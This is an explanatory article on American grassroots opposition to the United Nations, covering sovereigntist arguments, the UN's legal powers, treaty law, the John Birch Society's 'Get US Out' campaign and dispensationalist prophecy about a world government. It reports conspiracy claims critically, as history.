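# Grassroots anti-UN movements in the United States, from the John Birch Society to state bans on Agenda 21 and the dispute over AI governance

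## What American opponents of the United Nations fear, and what the UN can do

The United Nations, which has 193 member states, was founded in 1945 to prevent another world war and to promote cooperation on economic, social and humanitarian problems. The United States helped lead the drafting of its Charter, hosts its headquarters in New York and holds a permanent seat on its most powerful organ, the Security Council. Some Americans have opposed membership from the beginning. Since 1958, when Robert Welch founded the anti-communist John Birch Society, opponents have been continuously active outside Washington, in membership societies, churches, militias and county meetings. They have campaigned against Agenda 21, a UN plan for sustainable development, and, since 2023, against proposals for international control of artificial intelligence. Throughout, they have made much the same charge, that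 the UN is a step towards one-world government, a single authority ruling all nations.

### The claim and the people who make it

Sovereigntism is the view that international bodies and agreements should have little or no authority over the United States. The older label, isolationism, fits badly. A writer in The Dispatch observes that John Bolton, perhaps the most consistent living sovereigntist, has argued for decades that America should be more assertive as well as more independent.

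The elite strand of sovereigntism works through lawyers, scholars and officials. Spiro (2000), a critic of this strand, described it in *The New Sovereigntists* as a group of well-credentialed academics and think-tank analysts who want the United States to accept only the international rules that serve it. He distinguished their views from the "crude conspiracy theories" that had kept policy elites away from the cause during the Cold War. The populist strand works through mass campaigns. The historian Jennifer Mittelstadt discovered it by accident in the papers of local conservative groups and churches, as she recounts in *Perils of a World of "Sovereigntist" Nation States*, a panel transcript published by The UnPopulist (2025). Alongside the anti-communism and support for a strong military that she had expected, she found a fear of world government dating back to 1919, when the country debated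 joining the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor.

Believers argue, roughly, that no American politician could ask voters to accept a world government, because voters would refuse, so authority has to shift to it in stages. In their account, governments first sign a declaration of aims, which they do readily because it is not binding. A committee then reviews their progress. A treaty turns the aims into duties, and officials and judges read the duties more broadly than the signatories expected. At every stage, objectors hear that the step is small and voluntary. Voters never approve the whole transfer, and by the time anyone can see it, it is too late to vote it down.

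Opponents can make this argument about consent without alleging a conspiracy. Many in the populist strand do allege one, believing that powerful people planned the sequence from the start. Elite critics mostly describe the same mechanism without claiming that anyone planned it. Among the scholars Spiro quotes, Jack Goldsmith asked whether a human rights treaty's ban on discrimination by "status" might one day cover age, weight or beauty, and John Yoo warned that rule-making was passing to organisations without American openness or accountability.

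Spiro answered that the US Constitution's own guarantees were vague until courts gave them content, and that member states keep international organisations under tight control. The first answer is weaker than it looks, because Americans choose the presidents and senators who appoint their judges but have no such control over a treaty committee. Sovereigntists could also cite his prediction that foreign investors and consumers could put pressure directly on American companies and states, "circumventing and constraining" hostile policymakers in Washington, until the country complied with norms it had never accepted. He expected this pressure to make the states give up the death penalty in the long run, though Texas, one of his examples, still has it.

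Mittelstadt, a critic of the movement, reads its populist strand chiefly as a defence of racial and social hierarchy. Its adherents feared giving non-white and non-Christian nations a say over Americans, and later complained of an "Afro-Asian bloc" at the UN. But she also reports that opponents of the League thought it would displace the Constitution. On the same panel, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama defended a version of sovereigntism based on democracy, since a self-governing people has reason to resent instruction from dictatorships. Opponents' motives don't settle whether their objections are correct, because a segregationist could be right about what a treaty would do to state law.

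### What the UN can decide

The fifteen-member Security Council holds the UN's power to give member states binding orders on peace and security. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all member states agree to carry out its decisions. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order them to cut trade, transport, communications and diplomatic ties with a country, and it can authorise force. Such a decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The Council has no army. Article 43 provides for member states to make forces available to it, but only through special agreements that each country ratifies by its own constitutional process, and no country has ever concluded one.

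Defenders of the UN often cite Article 2(7), which bars the organisation from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". Opponents reply, correctly, that the same sentence makes an exception for enforcement measures. The United States' veto in the Security Council protects it from those measures.

The veto has limits that people who cite it as a safeguard often leave out. The president's delegate casts it, so it protects the executive branch better than it protects Congress. President Truman went to war in Korea in 1950 on the basis of Security Council resolutions, without a declaration of war, and the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who is not a sovereigntist, told The UnPopulist's panel that presidents in the 1990s often went to the Council first to get around Congress. The veto also cannot undo a resolution that has already passed. Sanctions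 with no end date continue until the Council lifts them, and any other permanent member can block that vote. Sanctions can bind private Americans, because the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the president turn the Council's economic orders into domestic rules with criminal penalties. Congress can still override them within the United States. In 1971 it reopened imports of chrome from white-ruled Rhodesia in open breach of a UN embargo, and a federal appeals court held in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972) that it was free to do so.

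The General Assembly, where every member has one vote, can discuss and recommend almost anything, but its resolutions do not bind governments except on money. The Assembly sets the UN's budget and divides the cost among members, so other countries can outvote the United States on what it owes. Under the Charter, a member that falls two years behind on its payments loses its vote in the Assembly.

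Most of the texts that have alarmed American campaigners are either treaties, which bind only the states that join them, or plans and declarations, which create no legal duty.

### From an international text to American law

Sovereigntists have good reason to complain that the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties has become easy to avoid. The president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty in the constitutional sense, and the Senate can attach conditions. But *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide written for Congress, cites estimates that more than 90 per cent of the country's international agreements never go through that process. These executive agreements can rest on an ordinary act of Congress, as the North American Free Trade Agreement did, on an earlier treaty, or on the president's own constitutional powers, which the Supreme Court accepted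 as a sufficient basis in *United States v. Belmont* (1937). No court has said which agreements must go to the Senate. When opponents of the trade agreement sued, a federal appeals court ruled in *Made in the USA Foundation v. United States* (2001) that this was a political question. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote.

Even after the United States joins an agreement, American courts may not be able to enforce it. Since *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), they have distinguished self-executing treaties, which operate as law on their own, from those that need a statute from Congress. A major modern test of this distinction involved José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican sentenced to death for murder in Texas. The authorities had not told him of his treaty right to contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's own court, ruled that he and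 fifty other Mexicans were entitled to have their convictions reviewed. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. Texas refused, and its solicitor general, Ted Cruz, argued the state's case before the U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled for Texas in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). The justices held that a member's promise in the UN Charter to comply with the world court commits its political branches to future action but is not law that judges can enforce. They reasoned that the only remedy for refusal lies in the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, and that a president cannot supply the missing statute by memorandum. The United States remained in breach of its international duty, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

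Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal statutes and self-executing treaties override state law. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a treaty as early as *Ware v. Hylton* (1796). A later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty (*Whitney v. Robertson*, 1888). The Constitution overrides both statutes and treaties. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the leading opinion declared that no agreement with a foreign nation can free any branch of government from constitutional restraints.

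The U.S. Supreme Court case that best supports sovereigntists' fears is *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). In 1913 Congress passed a law regulating the hunting of migratory birds, and two federal district courts struck it down as an intrusion on powers that the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states. The government then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the same birds, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued, and its lawyers argued that if a treaty could supply a power that Congress lacked, the president and the Senate could run a state's elections or give away its territory. "The question is not whether or not they will do these things", they wrote, but whether they had the power. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the law over two dissents. He allowed that the treaty power might have limits, but found nothing in the Tenth Amendment that barred this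 treaty.

*Holland* is still binding precedent, though the Court has shown some discomfort with it. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used a statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover. The justices declined to revisit *Holland* and ruled for her by presuming that Congress had not meant to take over ordinary local crime. So a treaty can expand federal power at the states' expense, but only if elected federal officials make the treaty and, in most cases, pass a law to carry it out.

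States have one firm defence, the anti-commandeering rule, under which Congress may not compel a state to enact or enforce a federal regulatory program. The Constitution Annotated (2022) traces the rule to *New York v. United States* (1992). The U.S. Supreme Court's *Printz v. United States* (1997) extended it to individual officers, in a case about a law that required local police to run background checks on handgun buyers. A state may therefore keep its own employees out of a federal program, though it cannot stop federal agents from enforcing a valid federal law. Congress can still attach conditions to grants, as *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) confirmed, and states that want the money often agree to things Congress could not order them to do.

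### Real proposals before 1958

The fear of world government had some basis before the John Birch Society existed. In the late 1940s, when the atomic bomb was new, world government was a respectable cause. The United World Federalists, who organised in 1947, wanted to turn the UN into a federation that could make and enforce law on armaments and war. In 1949 more than a hundred members of the House of Representatives, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution to make such a federation a fundamental objective of American foreign policy. About twenty state legislatures endorsed the idea during the decade, and several, including California's, asked for a convention to amend the US Constitution accordingly. Many of these legislatures rescinded their resolutions after the Korean War began and patriotic and veterans' groups mobilised. The federalists had campaigned openly,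 however, and they complained that the UN had no power to govern.

Court rulings also gave some grounds for the fear. In 1950 a California appeals court struck down a state law that barred Japanese immigrants from owning land because it conflicted with the human rights clauses of the UN Charter. Two years later, in *Sei Fujii v. State*, the state's supreme court rejected that reasoning and struck down the law under the Fourteenth Amendment instead. By then Senator John Bricker of Ohio was pressing for a constitutional amendment. One version, which Mulligan quotes, would have let a treaty take effect inside the country only through legislation that Congress could have passed without the treaty. That would have undone *Holland* and ended self-executing treaties. President Eisenhower fought the proposal as a threat to his conduct of foreign policy, and in February 1954 the Senate voted 60 to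 31 for a milder substitute, one vote short of the required two-thirds.

At the local level, the dispute was about schools. UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, published booklets for teachers, one of which included a complaint that families infect children with extreme nationalism. American schools did not have to follow the booklets, but teachers in Los Angeles had used a manual called *The "E" in UNESCO*. Parents and patriotic groups campaigned until the school board withdrew it.

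### What a text requires and what officials choose

The Los Angeles parents were objecting to a choice that their own school district had made. Many later disputes also depend on the difference between what a text legally requires and what officials may choose to do in its name. A UN plan cannot rezone a farm, but a county planner who admires the plan can write its aims into an ordinance that binds the farmer. If the farmer then says that the UN took his land rights, he is wrong about who made the law. The planner still doesn't address his complaint by replying that the UN plan is non-binding, because he is objecting to the effect of the ordinance.

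Congress has worried about the same drift. In 1969 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee complained of "commitment by accretion", in which a series of non-binding presidential statements came to seem as binding as a treaty. Since 2023 federal law has required the State Department to report significant non-binding instruments to Congress. Readers can check whether a text creates a duty by reading it alongside the statutes. To find out what officials have done with it, they have to look at grant conditions, council minutes and ordinances. If they object to what they find, the remedy is usually a local election.

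## The John Birch Society and "Get US Out", 1958 to the 1970s

The campaigns against world federalism and the UNESCO manual died down once they had succeeded, but Robert Welch, a candy manufacturer from Massachusetts, built the John Birch Society to carry on for decades even without success. Born in North Carolina in 1899, Welch had run sales and advertising for his brother's company and sat on the board of the National Association of Manufacturers. He belonged to the conservative wing of the Republican Party, whose candidate lost the 1952 presidential nomination to Dwight Eisenhower. Verhoeven (2015), in *The Rearguard of Freedom*, traces Welch's radicalism to Eisenhower's presidency. Eisenhower accepted the welfare state, appointed Earl Warren as chief justice and failed to push communism back abroad, and Welch came to believe that both parties had fallen to a communist conspiracy.

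In December 1958 Robert Welch gathered eleven men in Indianapolis, spoke to them for two days and published the speech as *The Blue Book of The John Birch Society*. He named the society after an American missionary and intelligence officer whom Chinese communists had killed in August 1945.

### Chapters, coordinators and the monthly Bulletin

Members met in chapters of ten to twenty, often in one another's homes. Headquarters in Belmont, Massachusetts, appointed their leaders. Welch promised "completely authoritarian control at all levels", because he thought communists would infiltrate and split any organisation that ran on votes. *The John Birch Society* (Kilmer and Jones, 1968), a Library of Congress report, reconstructs this structure from the society's own publications. Members' dues were at least $24 a year for men and $12 for women. By early 1961 Welch had twenty-eight people in the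 head office, about thirty salaried coordinators in the field and about a hundred more who worked at least partly as volunteers.

Welch set the members' tasks in a monthly *Bulletin*. They were to write to a named senator, circulate a petition, ask the public library for five conservative books, or join the parent-teacher association and try to take it over. In 1965 a television crew filmed a chapter meeting near Boston that the society had staged and rehearsed for the cameras. In the transcript published by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, the chapter leader discusses recruiting, the movement to impeach Warren, and "Get US Out" of the United Nations, which was an item every month.

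A small membership could produce a lot of material this way. In 1960 the society put out 600,000 postcards against a summit meeting with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. When the summit collapsed, Welch gave the postcards part of the credit, although the immediate cause was the Soviet downing of an American spy plane two weeks earlier. By the end of 1967 the society also ran about 400 bookshops, a speakers' bureau and a weekly radio programme on more than a hundred stations. Members showed filmstrips such as *Communism on the Map* to churches, clubs and neighbours.

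Nobody outside the society ever counted its members, and Welch published no regular figures. In September 1965 he told reporters that it had between 60,000 and 100,000 members. Two months later he said it had about 80,000, in 5,000 chapters. He put its budget for the year at $5 million to $6 million, which The Washington Post estimated was almost twice the Republican National Committee's. Historians' estimates mostly fall within Welch's membership range. Verhoeven gives a peak of 60,000 to 100,000, and The Saturday Evening Post's *The Rise and Fall of the John Birch Society* gives 95,000 by 1965. Welch had set out to recruit a million members, ten times the highest of these figures.

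### A conspiracy that worked from within

While most American anti-communists in these years feared the Soviet army and its missiles, Welch and his allies feared subversion. Reynolds (2016) explains in *The Not-So-Far Right* that they thought military containment would achieve little, because communism spread through governments, schools and churches. Welch even regarded large defence budgets as a trick to bring in socialism under the pretext of fighting it. Someone who mainly feared a Soviet attack could dismiss the UN as a debating hall, but it mattered a great deal to people who feared that American officials would hand the country over to it.

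At the founding meeting, Welch had already warned of a "gradual surrender of American sovereignty, piece by piece and step by step" to international bodies, and he considered the UN the outstanding example. The New American's *Beating the United Nations* quotes his *Bulletin* of May 1960, where he called the organisation "hopelessly venal, immoral, and degraded at every level". He wrote that "a determination to help the Communists and harm their enemies" drove all its important decisions.

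Welch had two independent objections to the UN. The first followed from the society's motto, "less government and more responsibility". A world government would add another layer of rule, the most distant of all, so he would have opposed it whoever ran it. The second was his belief that communists had designed the UN and controlled it, which led him to conclude that no reform could help. "You don't reform the rats and fleas that spread the bubonic plague", he wrote in January 1962. *Blazing the Trail to Get US Out!* (Benoit, 2024), the society's own history of the campaign, quotes the passage with approval.

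The claim of communist control was much harder to prove. Benoit reasonably begins with Alger Hiss, the State Department official who served as secretary-general of the 1945 San Francisco conference that wrote the Charter. Most historians now accept that Hiss had spied for the Soviet Union, and a jury convicted him of perjury in 1950. Harry Dexter White, a Treasury official in the American delegation, had also passed information to Moscow. In 1952 a Senate inquiry reported a heavy concentration of communists among the UN's American employees.

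Writers outside the society used the same material, sometimes carelessly. Johnson (1960), a Florida schoolteacher, wrote in the article *The United Nations* that Hiss had been the first Secretary-General of the UN itself, but that was the Norwegian Trygve Lie. Johnson also described a deal under which a communist would always chair the Security Council as its "military head", but the chair rotates among the members every month. By custom a Soviet national did hold the secretariat post that dealt with the Council's business, but he commanded no troops, and an American general led the UN's forces against a communist army in Korea.

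Welch explained Korea by claiming that communists had secretly run both sides. He explained away other awkward facts in the same way. In December 1959 he called Dag Hammarskjöld, the Secretary-General, a "toady of the Kremlin". Within a year Khrushchev was demanding Hammarskjöld's removal. Welch told members to support the demand but described it as "phony". Because he treated even Soviet hostility to the UN's chief official as a Soviet trick, it is hard to think of anything Moscow could have done that would have counted against his theory.

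### Katanga

The UN's war in the Congo gave the society a stronger argument against the UN. Belgium left the Congo in June 1960, and within two weeks Moise Tshombe, an anti-communist, declared the mining province of Katanga independent, with Belgian support. The Security Council sent troops to the Congo and in 1961 authorised them to use force, first to prevent civil war and then to remove foreign mercenaries. UN troops fought Katanga's army that September and December and ended the secession in January 1963. The United States supplied much of the operation's money and transport.

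Time reported that in December 1961 the society's council broke its own rule against official statements and condemned American "collusion with the United Nations" in destroying Katanga's independence by force. Benoit writes that UN forces bombed hospitals and killed civilians, and quotes a telegram of protest from the forty-six doctors of Elisabethville, Katanga's capital. UN fire did hit hospitals, and in 1965 the UN agreed to pay Belgium $1.5 million for harm its troops had done to Belgian nationals.

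A UN army put down the breakaway government in Katanga, and an American president helped it do so without a declaration of war. This gave Birch Society members reasonable grounds to doubt the assurance that the UN was harmless because it had no army. But the operation is poor evidence that communists controlled the UN. The Soviet Union was furious at the way Hammarskjöld ran it and refused to pay its share. The United States backed the UN largely because it feared that a broken-up Congo would turn to Moscow.

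Jennifer Mittelstadt sees populist sovereigntism as mainly a defence of racial hierarchy. In 1966 the *Bulletin* named Katanga and white-ruled Rhodesia as the friends the UN was tearing down, and Welch treated the American civil rights movement as a communist operation. But he also boasted of two all-Black chapters and said he had turned away a prospective chapter for its extreme racist views, and Katanga's leader, Tshombe, was a Black African. Race clearly shaped which foreign governments the society thought worth defending, but it doesn't explain the objection to international armies.

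### "Freedom From War"

The strongest document in the society's hands came from the American government. On 25 September 1961 President Kennedy presented a disarmament plan to the General Assembly, and the State Department's *Freedom From War* (1961) set it out for the public as Publication 7277. The plan had three stages:

- **First stage:** The United States and the Soviet Union would each cut their forces to 2.1 million men, stop making nuclear material for weapons and join a ban on nuclear tests. An International Disarmament Organization, within the UN, would verify the cuts.
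- **Second stage:** Countries would create a permanent UN Peace Force, reduce their nuclear stocks and close or convert agreed military bases.
- **Third stage:** Each country would keep only the non-nuclear forces it needed for internal order. None would have the "military power to challenge the progressively strengthened U.N. Peace Force".

Welch did not have to exaggerate the plan much. By the third stage, a country would have little more than a police force, and its independence would depend on the good behaviour of whoever directed the UN's army. The plan's stated goal was a world of "independent states", inspectors had to verify each stage before the next could begin, and no measure was to harm any country's security. Those safeguards protected a country only on the way to the third stage. The new disarmament organisation would decide when to move from one stage to the next. The outline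 gave the major powers permanent seats on the organisation's commission but did not mention a veto.

In April 1962, however, Welch told members that Congress had already passed legislation to make a UN force responsible for protecting the country. The law he meant, the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, created an agency to study and negotiate arms control. The act also barred any action that would oblige the United States to disarm, except through a treaty or a further act of Congress. *Freedom From War* only called on governments to negotiate a detailed plan.

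That same month the State Department expanded the paper into the outline of a treaty, which American negotiators took to disarmament talks in Geneva. The talks on general disarmament produced no agreement, chiefly because the two sides could not agree on inspection. Kennedy, meanwhile, was increasing the defence budget. Several measures from the first stage became separate treaties: a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, a ban on placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit in 1967 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. No government created the Peace Force. Benoit notes that, as far as he knows, Washington never formally withdrew the original plan. He says the society had much to do with stopping it, but the deadlock with Moscow is enough to explain why it failed.

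When the government's printing of the paper ran out, the society reprinted the text unaltered and sold it at seven copies for a dollar, with a notice calling it too important to remain out of print. Members could then give a neighbour the government's own text and ask him to read it for himself. Some neighbours may have liked the plan. *The Context for UNA-USA Programs and Activities* (Elmendorf and Sun, 2015) reproduces a 1955 poll in which 40 per cent of Americans wanted to strengthen the UN into a world government with control over all armed forces, including those of the United States, and 42 per cent did not.

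The society later found an equally useful text in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. In April 1974 Richard Gardner, a law professor who had served in Kennedy's State Department, argued there that the "house of world order" would have to be built from the bottom up. He wrote that "an end run around national sovereignty, eroding it piece by piece", would achieve more than a frontal assault. The phrase is very close to Welch's from 1958, but Gardner was recommending the approach. His article shows that a well-placed internationalist favoured the gradual method that sovereigntists said they feared. It doesn't prove that anyone in office was following a plan, because Gardner was a private citizen proposing that governments build up specialised institutions by agreement.

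### From Christmas decorations to the "Day of Shame"

The society's first actions against the UN were small and local. In 1959 it claimed to have kept UN emblems out of the Christmas decorations in Boston's department stores, and a chapter in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, persuaded the schools to celebrate United States Day instead of United Nations Day. In late 1960 Welch asked members to refuse greeting cards from UNICEF, the UN's children's fund. Members also objected to UNICEF's Halloween collections, in which children carried coin boxes from door to door. The sums were small, but members thought the boxes taught children to trust the UN.

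In a recruiting leaflet from around 1961, the society listed getting the UN out of the country among the things it saw no chance of achieving for the present. In January 1962, a month after the council's protest over Katanga, Welch nevertheless announced US withdrawal from the UN as a "long-range project". That September he told members to write to their governors and ask them not to proclaim United Nations Day on 24 October. He said the governors of Montana and Mississippi had declined to proclaim it the year before.

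Few Americans agreed with him. In the figures that Elmendorf and Sun collected, 5 per cent wanted to leave the UN in 1962 and 90 per cent wanted to stay. In 1967, after five years of billboards, bumper stickers and pamphlets, 10 per cent wanted to leave and 85 per cent wanted to stay.

Welch tried to tie the UN to whatever worried people most. In May 1966 he gave members two themes for their letters and speeches. The first was that the United States had to leave the UN to win in Vietnam, because the UN ultimately controlled the war. The UN did not control the war, which the Security Council never authorised and American commanders ran. The second was that membership made Americans responsible for helping their enemies and ruining their friends.

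The society's best-documented petition of the 1960s called on Congress to stop aid to communist governments and did not mention leaving the UN. It had more than 675,000 signatures by December 1967. "Get US Out" also competed with other campaigns. Kilmer and Jones record that Welch devoted the whole January 1961 *Bulletin* to the movement to impeach Warren. In 1965 he made the civil rights movement the society's principal target.

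The society gained a new grievance against the UN in October 1971, when the General Assembly gave China's seat to the communist government in Beijing and removed the delegates of the Republic of China, which had governed only Taiwan and some smaller islands since 1949. A year later the society declared the UN's anniversary a "Day of Shame". *Birch Society Designates Day of Shame*, a report in a local Utah newspaper, describes the campaign in the small town of Manti. Volunteers handed out flyers for four days, and their leader, Bruce Johnson, ended the campaign by showing a filmstrip, *The United Nations Peace Dove Unmasked*, at his home.

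Johnson said the Assembly had broken the Charter, and he had an arguable case. The Charter allows the Assembly to expel a member only if the Security Council recommends it, and both the United States and Taiwan's government could have vetoed a recommendation. The Assembly avoided this problem by treating the matter as a question of who represented China. An American motion to require a two-thirds majority failed by 59 votes to 55, and the resolution then passed by 76 to 35. Johnson also described the vote as an anniversary insult, but it took place on 25 October, the day after the anniversary.

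In October 1973 the society added a national petition asking Congress to withdraw the United States from the UN. In *Protest UN Support*, Johnson told the newspaper that it would not be easy to get five million signatures, "or even one million". He also said that "Get US Out" billboards stood in nearly every state. Benoit's history gives no final count for the petition, and Congress did not act on it.

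Johnson still believed that communists controlled the UN, but by then he also claimed that non-communist leaders, including Nelson Rockefeller, Henry Kissinger and Richard Nixon, were working to merge the free world with the communist bloc under one government. Welch had already broadened the theory in a 1966 essay that traced the conspiracy back to the eighteenth century and treated communism as only its latest form. This change made the theory even harder to test and meant that believers could hold on to it after the Soviet Union collapsed.

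The China vote damaged the UN's reputation more than the society had. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought the UN was doing a good job fell from 44 per cent in 1970 to 35 per cent in the days after the vote. But most of those who were disappointed still wanted the United States to remain a member. In 1973, 15 per cent of Americans favoured leaving and 79 per cent favoured staying. Gallup's own figures two years later were 11 and 75 per cent.

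### Buckley, Goldwater and Reagan

William F. Buckley, who founded the conservative magazine *National Review* in 1955, was at first close to an ally of Welch. Welch gave the magazine $1,000 in its first year and another $1,000 in 1957, according to Buckley's biographer (Felzenberg 2017). They quarrelled in 1959 over Boris Pasternak's novel *Doctor Zhivago*, which Buckley admired as an indictment of Soviet life and Welch thought was a Soviet plant. Yet they agreed about the UN's war in the Congo. In December 1961 Buckley helped organise the American Committee for Aid to Katanga Freedom Fighters, and Welch sent its newspaper advertisement to every chapter.

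Buckley and Welch fell out over Welch's claims of a communist conspiracy. In *The Politician*, a manuscript he circulated privately in the 1950s, Welch wrote that Eisenhower was "a dedicated, conscious agent of the Communist conspiracy". Newspapers reported the charge in 1960. Welch replied that the manuscript was a confidential letter and that many members had never heard of its opinions. Buckley feared, with some reason, that liberals would use the manuscript to discredit every conservative. Felzenberg writes that after Kennedy attacked "discordant voices of extremism" in 1961, the tax authorities began a test audit of twenty-two organisations that the administration considered extremist.

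Early in 1962 Buckley and the writer Russell Kirk met Senator Barry Goldwater of Arizona in a Palm Beach hotel to discuss what to do about the society, according to the history website Bunk. Goldwater was thinking of running for president and did not want to lose the society's members, whom he called "nice people", so *National Review* attacked Welch alone. The attack had little effect on the society's popularity, according to the Claremont Review of Books' *Extremism and Moderation*. Richard Nixon, who was running for governor of California that year, repudiated the society outright.

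Members then worked hard for Goldwater, and Verhoeven credits them with an important part in the conservative capture of the 1964 Republican convention. Goldwater lost to Lyndon Johnson, who took 61 per cent of the vote. The defeat strengthened the society, at least at first, and Welch said that membership "mushroomed" after the election. The historian Matthew Dallek told Michigan Public (2024) that many commentators had taken the result for the "death knell of extremism". Welch also claimed, in an editorial that Time mocked, that Johnson's voters had in effect voted to disarm the United States completely.

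In August 1965 Buckley, by then a candidate for mayor of New York, attacked the society itself. He took ten statements from a single issue of its magazine, *American Opinion*, which estimated that communists influenced or controlled 60 to 80 per cent of the country's political and economic life, and asked how members could put up with "such paranoid and unpatriotic drivel". *National Review* followed with a special issue in October, which included supporting comments from Goldwater and Senator John Tower. Dallek has argued that Buckley broke only with Welch, never really with the society. Felzenberg, replying in *National Review* (2023), points to these columns and to the subscribers and donors *National Review* lost because of them. Felzenberg is right about what Buckley did in 1965, though historians still dispute whether the exclusion ever held.

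Conservatives' objections to Welch may have had as much to do with Vietnam as with paranoia. In a second essay, Bunk stresses that the columnists Frank Meyer and James Burnham used the special issue to attack Welch for opposing the war effort. Buckley had shared much of the hostility to the UN, so that was not the offence. Conservatives could leave the society and still object to world government.

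Ronald Reagan handled the question more lightly when he ran for governor of California in 1966. He criticised Welch but did not reject the votes of Birch Society members, saying that anyone who supported him was accepting his philosophy and that he was not accepting theirs. He won by almost a million votes.

### Decline

The society was already quarrelling by then. Welch had first opposed American involvement in Vietnam and later demanded that the country either win or get out. Slobodan Draskovich resigned from the council over this in August 1966. Revilo Oliver, a classics professor, left in the same period, after a speech that Reynolds calls brazenly racist. Welch spent the summer travelling between feuding chapters. In a passage quoted in Time's *Bedeviled Birchers*, he wrote that his efforts had mostly got him "completely splattered with oil". The political scientist Fred Grupp, who had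 surveyed members in 1965, found a further cause of the society's troubles in Johnson's decision to send more troops, which had weakened its best recruiting issue, the complaint that Washington did not want to win.

In September 1967 The Wall Street Journal reported that the society was losing members and money, and that former aides blamed Welch's rigid, autocratic rule. Welch denied the losses but conceded that the society had stopped growing. He had designed its structure to keep out factions, so dissatisfied members had no way to change the leadership and could only leave. Larry McDonald, a Georgia congressman, took over as chairman in 1983. He died that September, when a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner he was on.

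Welch died in January 1985. In that year's General Social Survey, 17 per cent of Americans wanted to leave the UN, more than three times the share Gallup had found when his campaign began. The society helped keep the idea in circulation. But support for leaving rose while the society's membership fell, and Elmendorf and Sun link the UN's loss of favour in the 1970s to its own decisions, among them the China vote and the General Assembly's 1975 resolution calling Zionism a form of racism.

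## Bible prophecy and the Antichrist's world government

Robert Welch believed that Americans could still defeat the conspiracy he described. Many conservative Protestants were less hopeful, because they thought the Bible foretold a world government that nobody could prevent. According to The New York Times, Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), a guide to these prophecies, was the bestselling non-fiction book of the 1970s. Its readers could distrust the UN without believing that communists ran it.

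Their belief is a form of premillennialism, which holds that Christ will return before a thousand-year reign on earth. The popular American version, dispensational premillennialism, comes from John Nelson Darby, a clergyman who left the Church of Ireland in the 1830s and became a leader of the Plymouth Brethren. Darby divided history into periods, or dispensations, and taught that God has separate plans for Israel and for the church. In 1909 Oxford University Press published a Bible with notes by the American pastor Cyrus Scofield, who explained Darby's scheme alongside the verses. The book sold millions of copies.

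### The order of events

The timetable comes from Daniel 9, where an angel announces "seventy weeks" for the Jewish people and Jerusalem. Scofield, in *Scofield Reference Bible Notes, Daniel 9*, takes each week as seven years, which makes 490 years in all. He starts the count when a Persian king allowed the Jews to rebuild Jerusalem, somewhere between 454 and 444 BC. Sixty-nine weeks, or 483 years, then run out between about AD 30 and 40, close to the crucifixion. Scofield places the whole history of the church after the sixty-ninth week, which leaves one week of seven years still to come. Dispensationalists expect the following events:

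1. Christ takes all true Christians up to heaven, an event known as the rapture. The main text is 1 Thessalonians 4.
2. The force that holds back evil departs with them. The author of 2 Thessalonians 2 writes that something restrains a "man of sin" until it is out of the way, and dispensationalists usually identify it as the Holy Spirit working through the church.
3. A ruler takes charge of ten kingdoms, which the ten horns of the beasts in Daniel 7 and Revelation 13 represent. He makes a seven-year covenant with the Jews, and people welcome him as a peacemaker. Daniel 8 describes a king who "by peace shall destroy many".
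4. Halfway through the seven years he breaks the covenant and sits in the temple in Jerusalem, claiming to be God. The great tribulation follows, a time of war, disaster and persecution.
5. A religious leader makes everyone worship the ruler and take a mark on the right hand or forehead. Under Revelation 13, anyone without the mark, which is the ruler's name or its number, 666, may not buy or sell.
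6. Christ returns, destroys the ruler and begins the thousand-year reign.

Most popular writers call the political ruler the Antichrist. Scofield gave that name to the religious leader, and in *Scofield Reference Bible Notes, Revelation 13* he confined the ten kingdoms to the lands of ancient Rome. Later authors who describe a worldwide government rely mainly on Revelation 13:7, where the beast receives power over "all kindreds, and tongues, and nations".

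### Other Christian readings

Most of the world's Christians belong to churches that reject this scheme. Catholic, Orthodox, Lutheran and Reformed theologians generally take the thousand years as a symbol of the present age and expect no separate rapture. Some premillennialists also reject the early rapture and expect Christians to live through the tribulation. The Protestant reformers identified the Antichrist with the papacy. Most academic scholars think Daniel 9 is about Antiochus IV, a Greek king who stopped the Jewish sacrifices in the 160s BC. They think the beast of Revelation is the Roman Empire or the emperor Nero, whose name in Hebrew letters adds up to 666.

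Each of these readings has difficulties. Park Street Church (2020), an evangelical congregation in Boston, objects that Daniel 9:26 would require Antiochus to have destroyed Jerusalem and its temple, which he did not do. The weakest point in the dispensational reading is the gap of nearly two thousand years before the last of Daniel's seventy weeks. Daniel does not mention the gap, and Scofield wrote that God had hidden it from the Old Testament prophets. Without it, Daniel 9 does not describe a ruler or a seven-year treaty still to come.

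### From the League of Nations to the bar code

When politicians began planning the League of Nations after the First World War, Darby's followers felt vindicated. In *Chapter Thirteen The Two Beasts*, a 1919 lecture on a Plymouth Brethren website, the preacher recalled that people used to ridicule anyone who predicted a federation of nations. He would not say what the current plans would lead to, because he believed the prophesied federation would form only after the rapture. He expected ten nations, tired of conflict, to elect one man to lead them, who would then throw off all restraint, as Napoleon had done after the French chose him as first consul. Secular sovereigntists also argue that such a leader would escape restraint, but without relying on prophecy.

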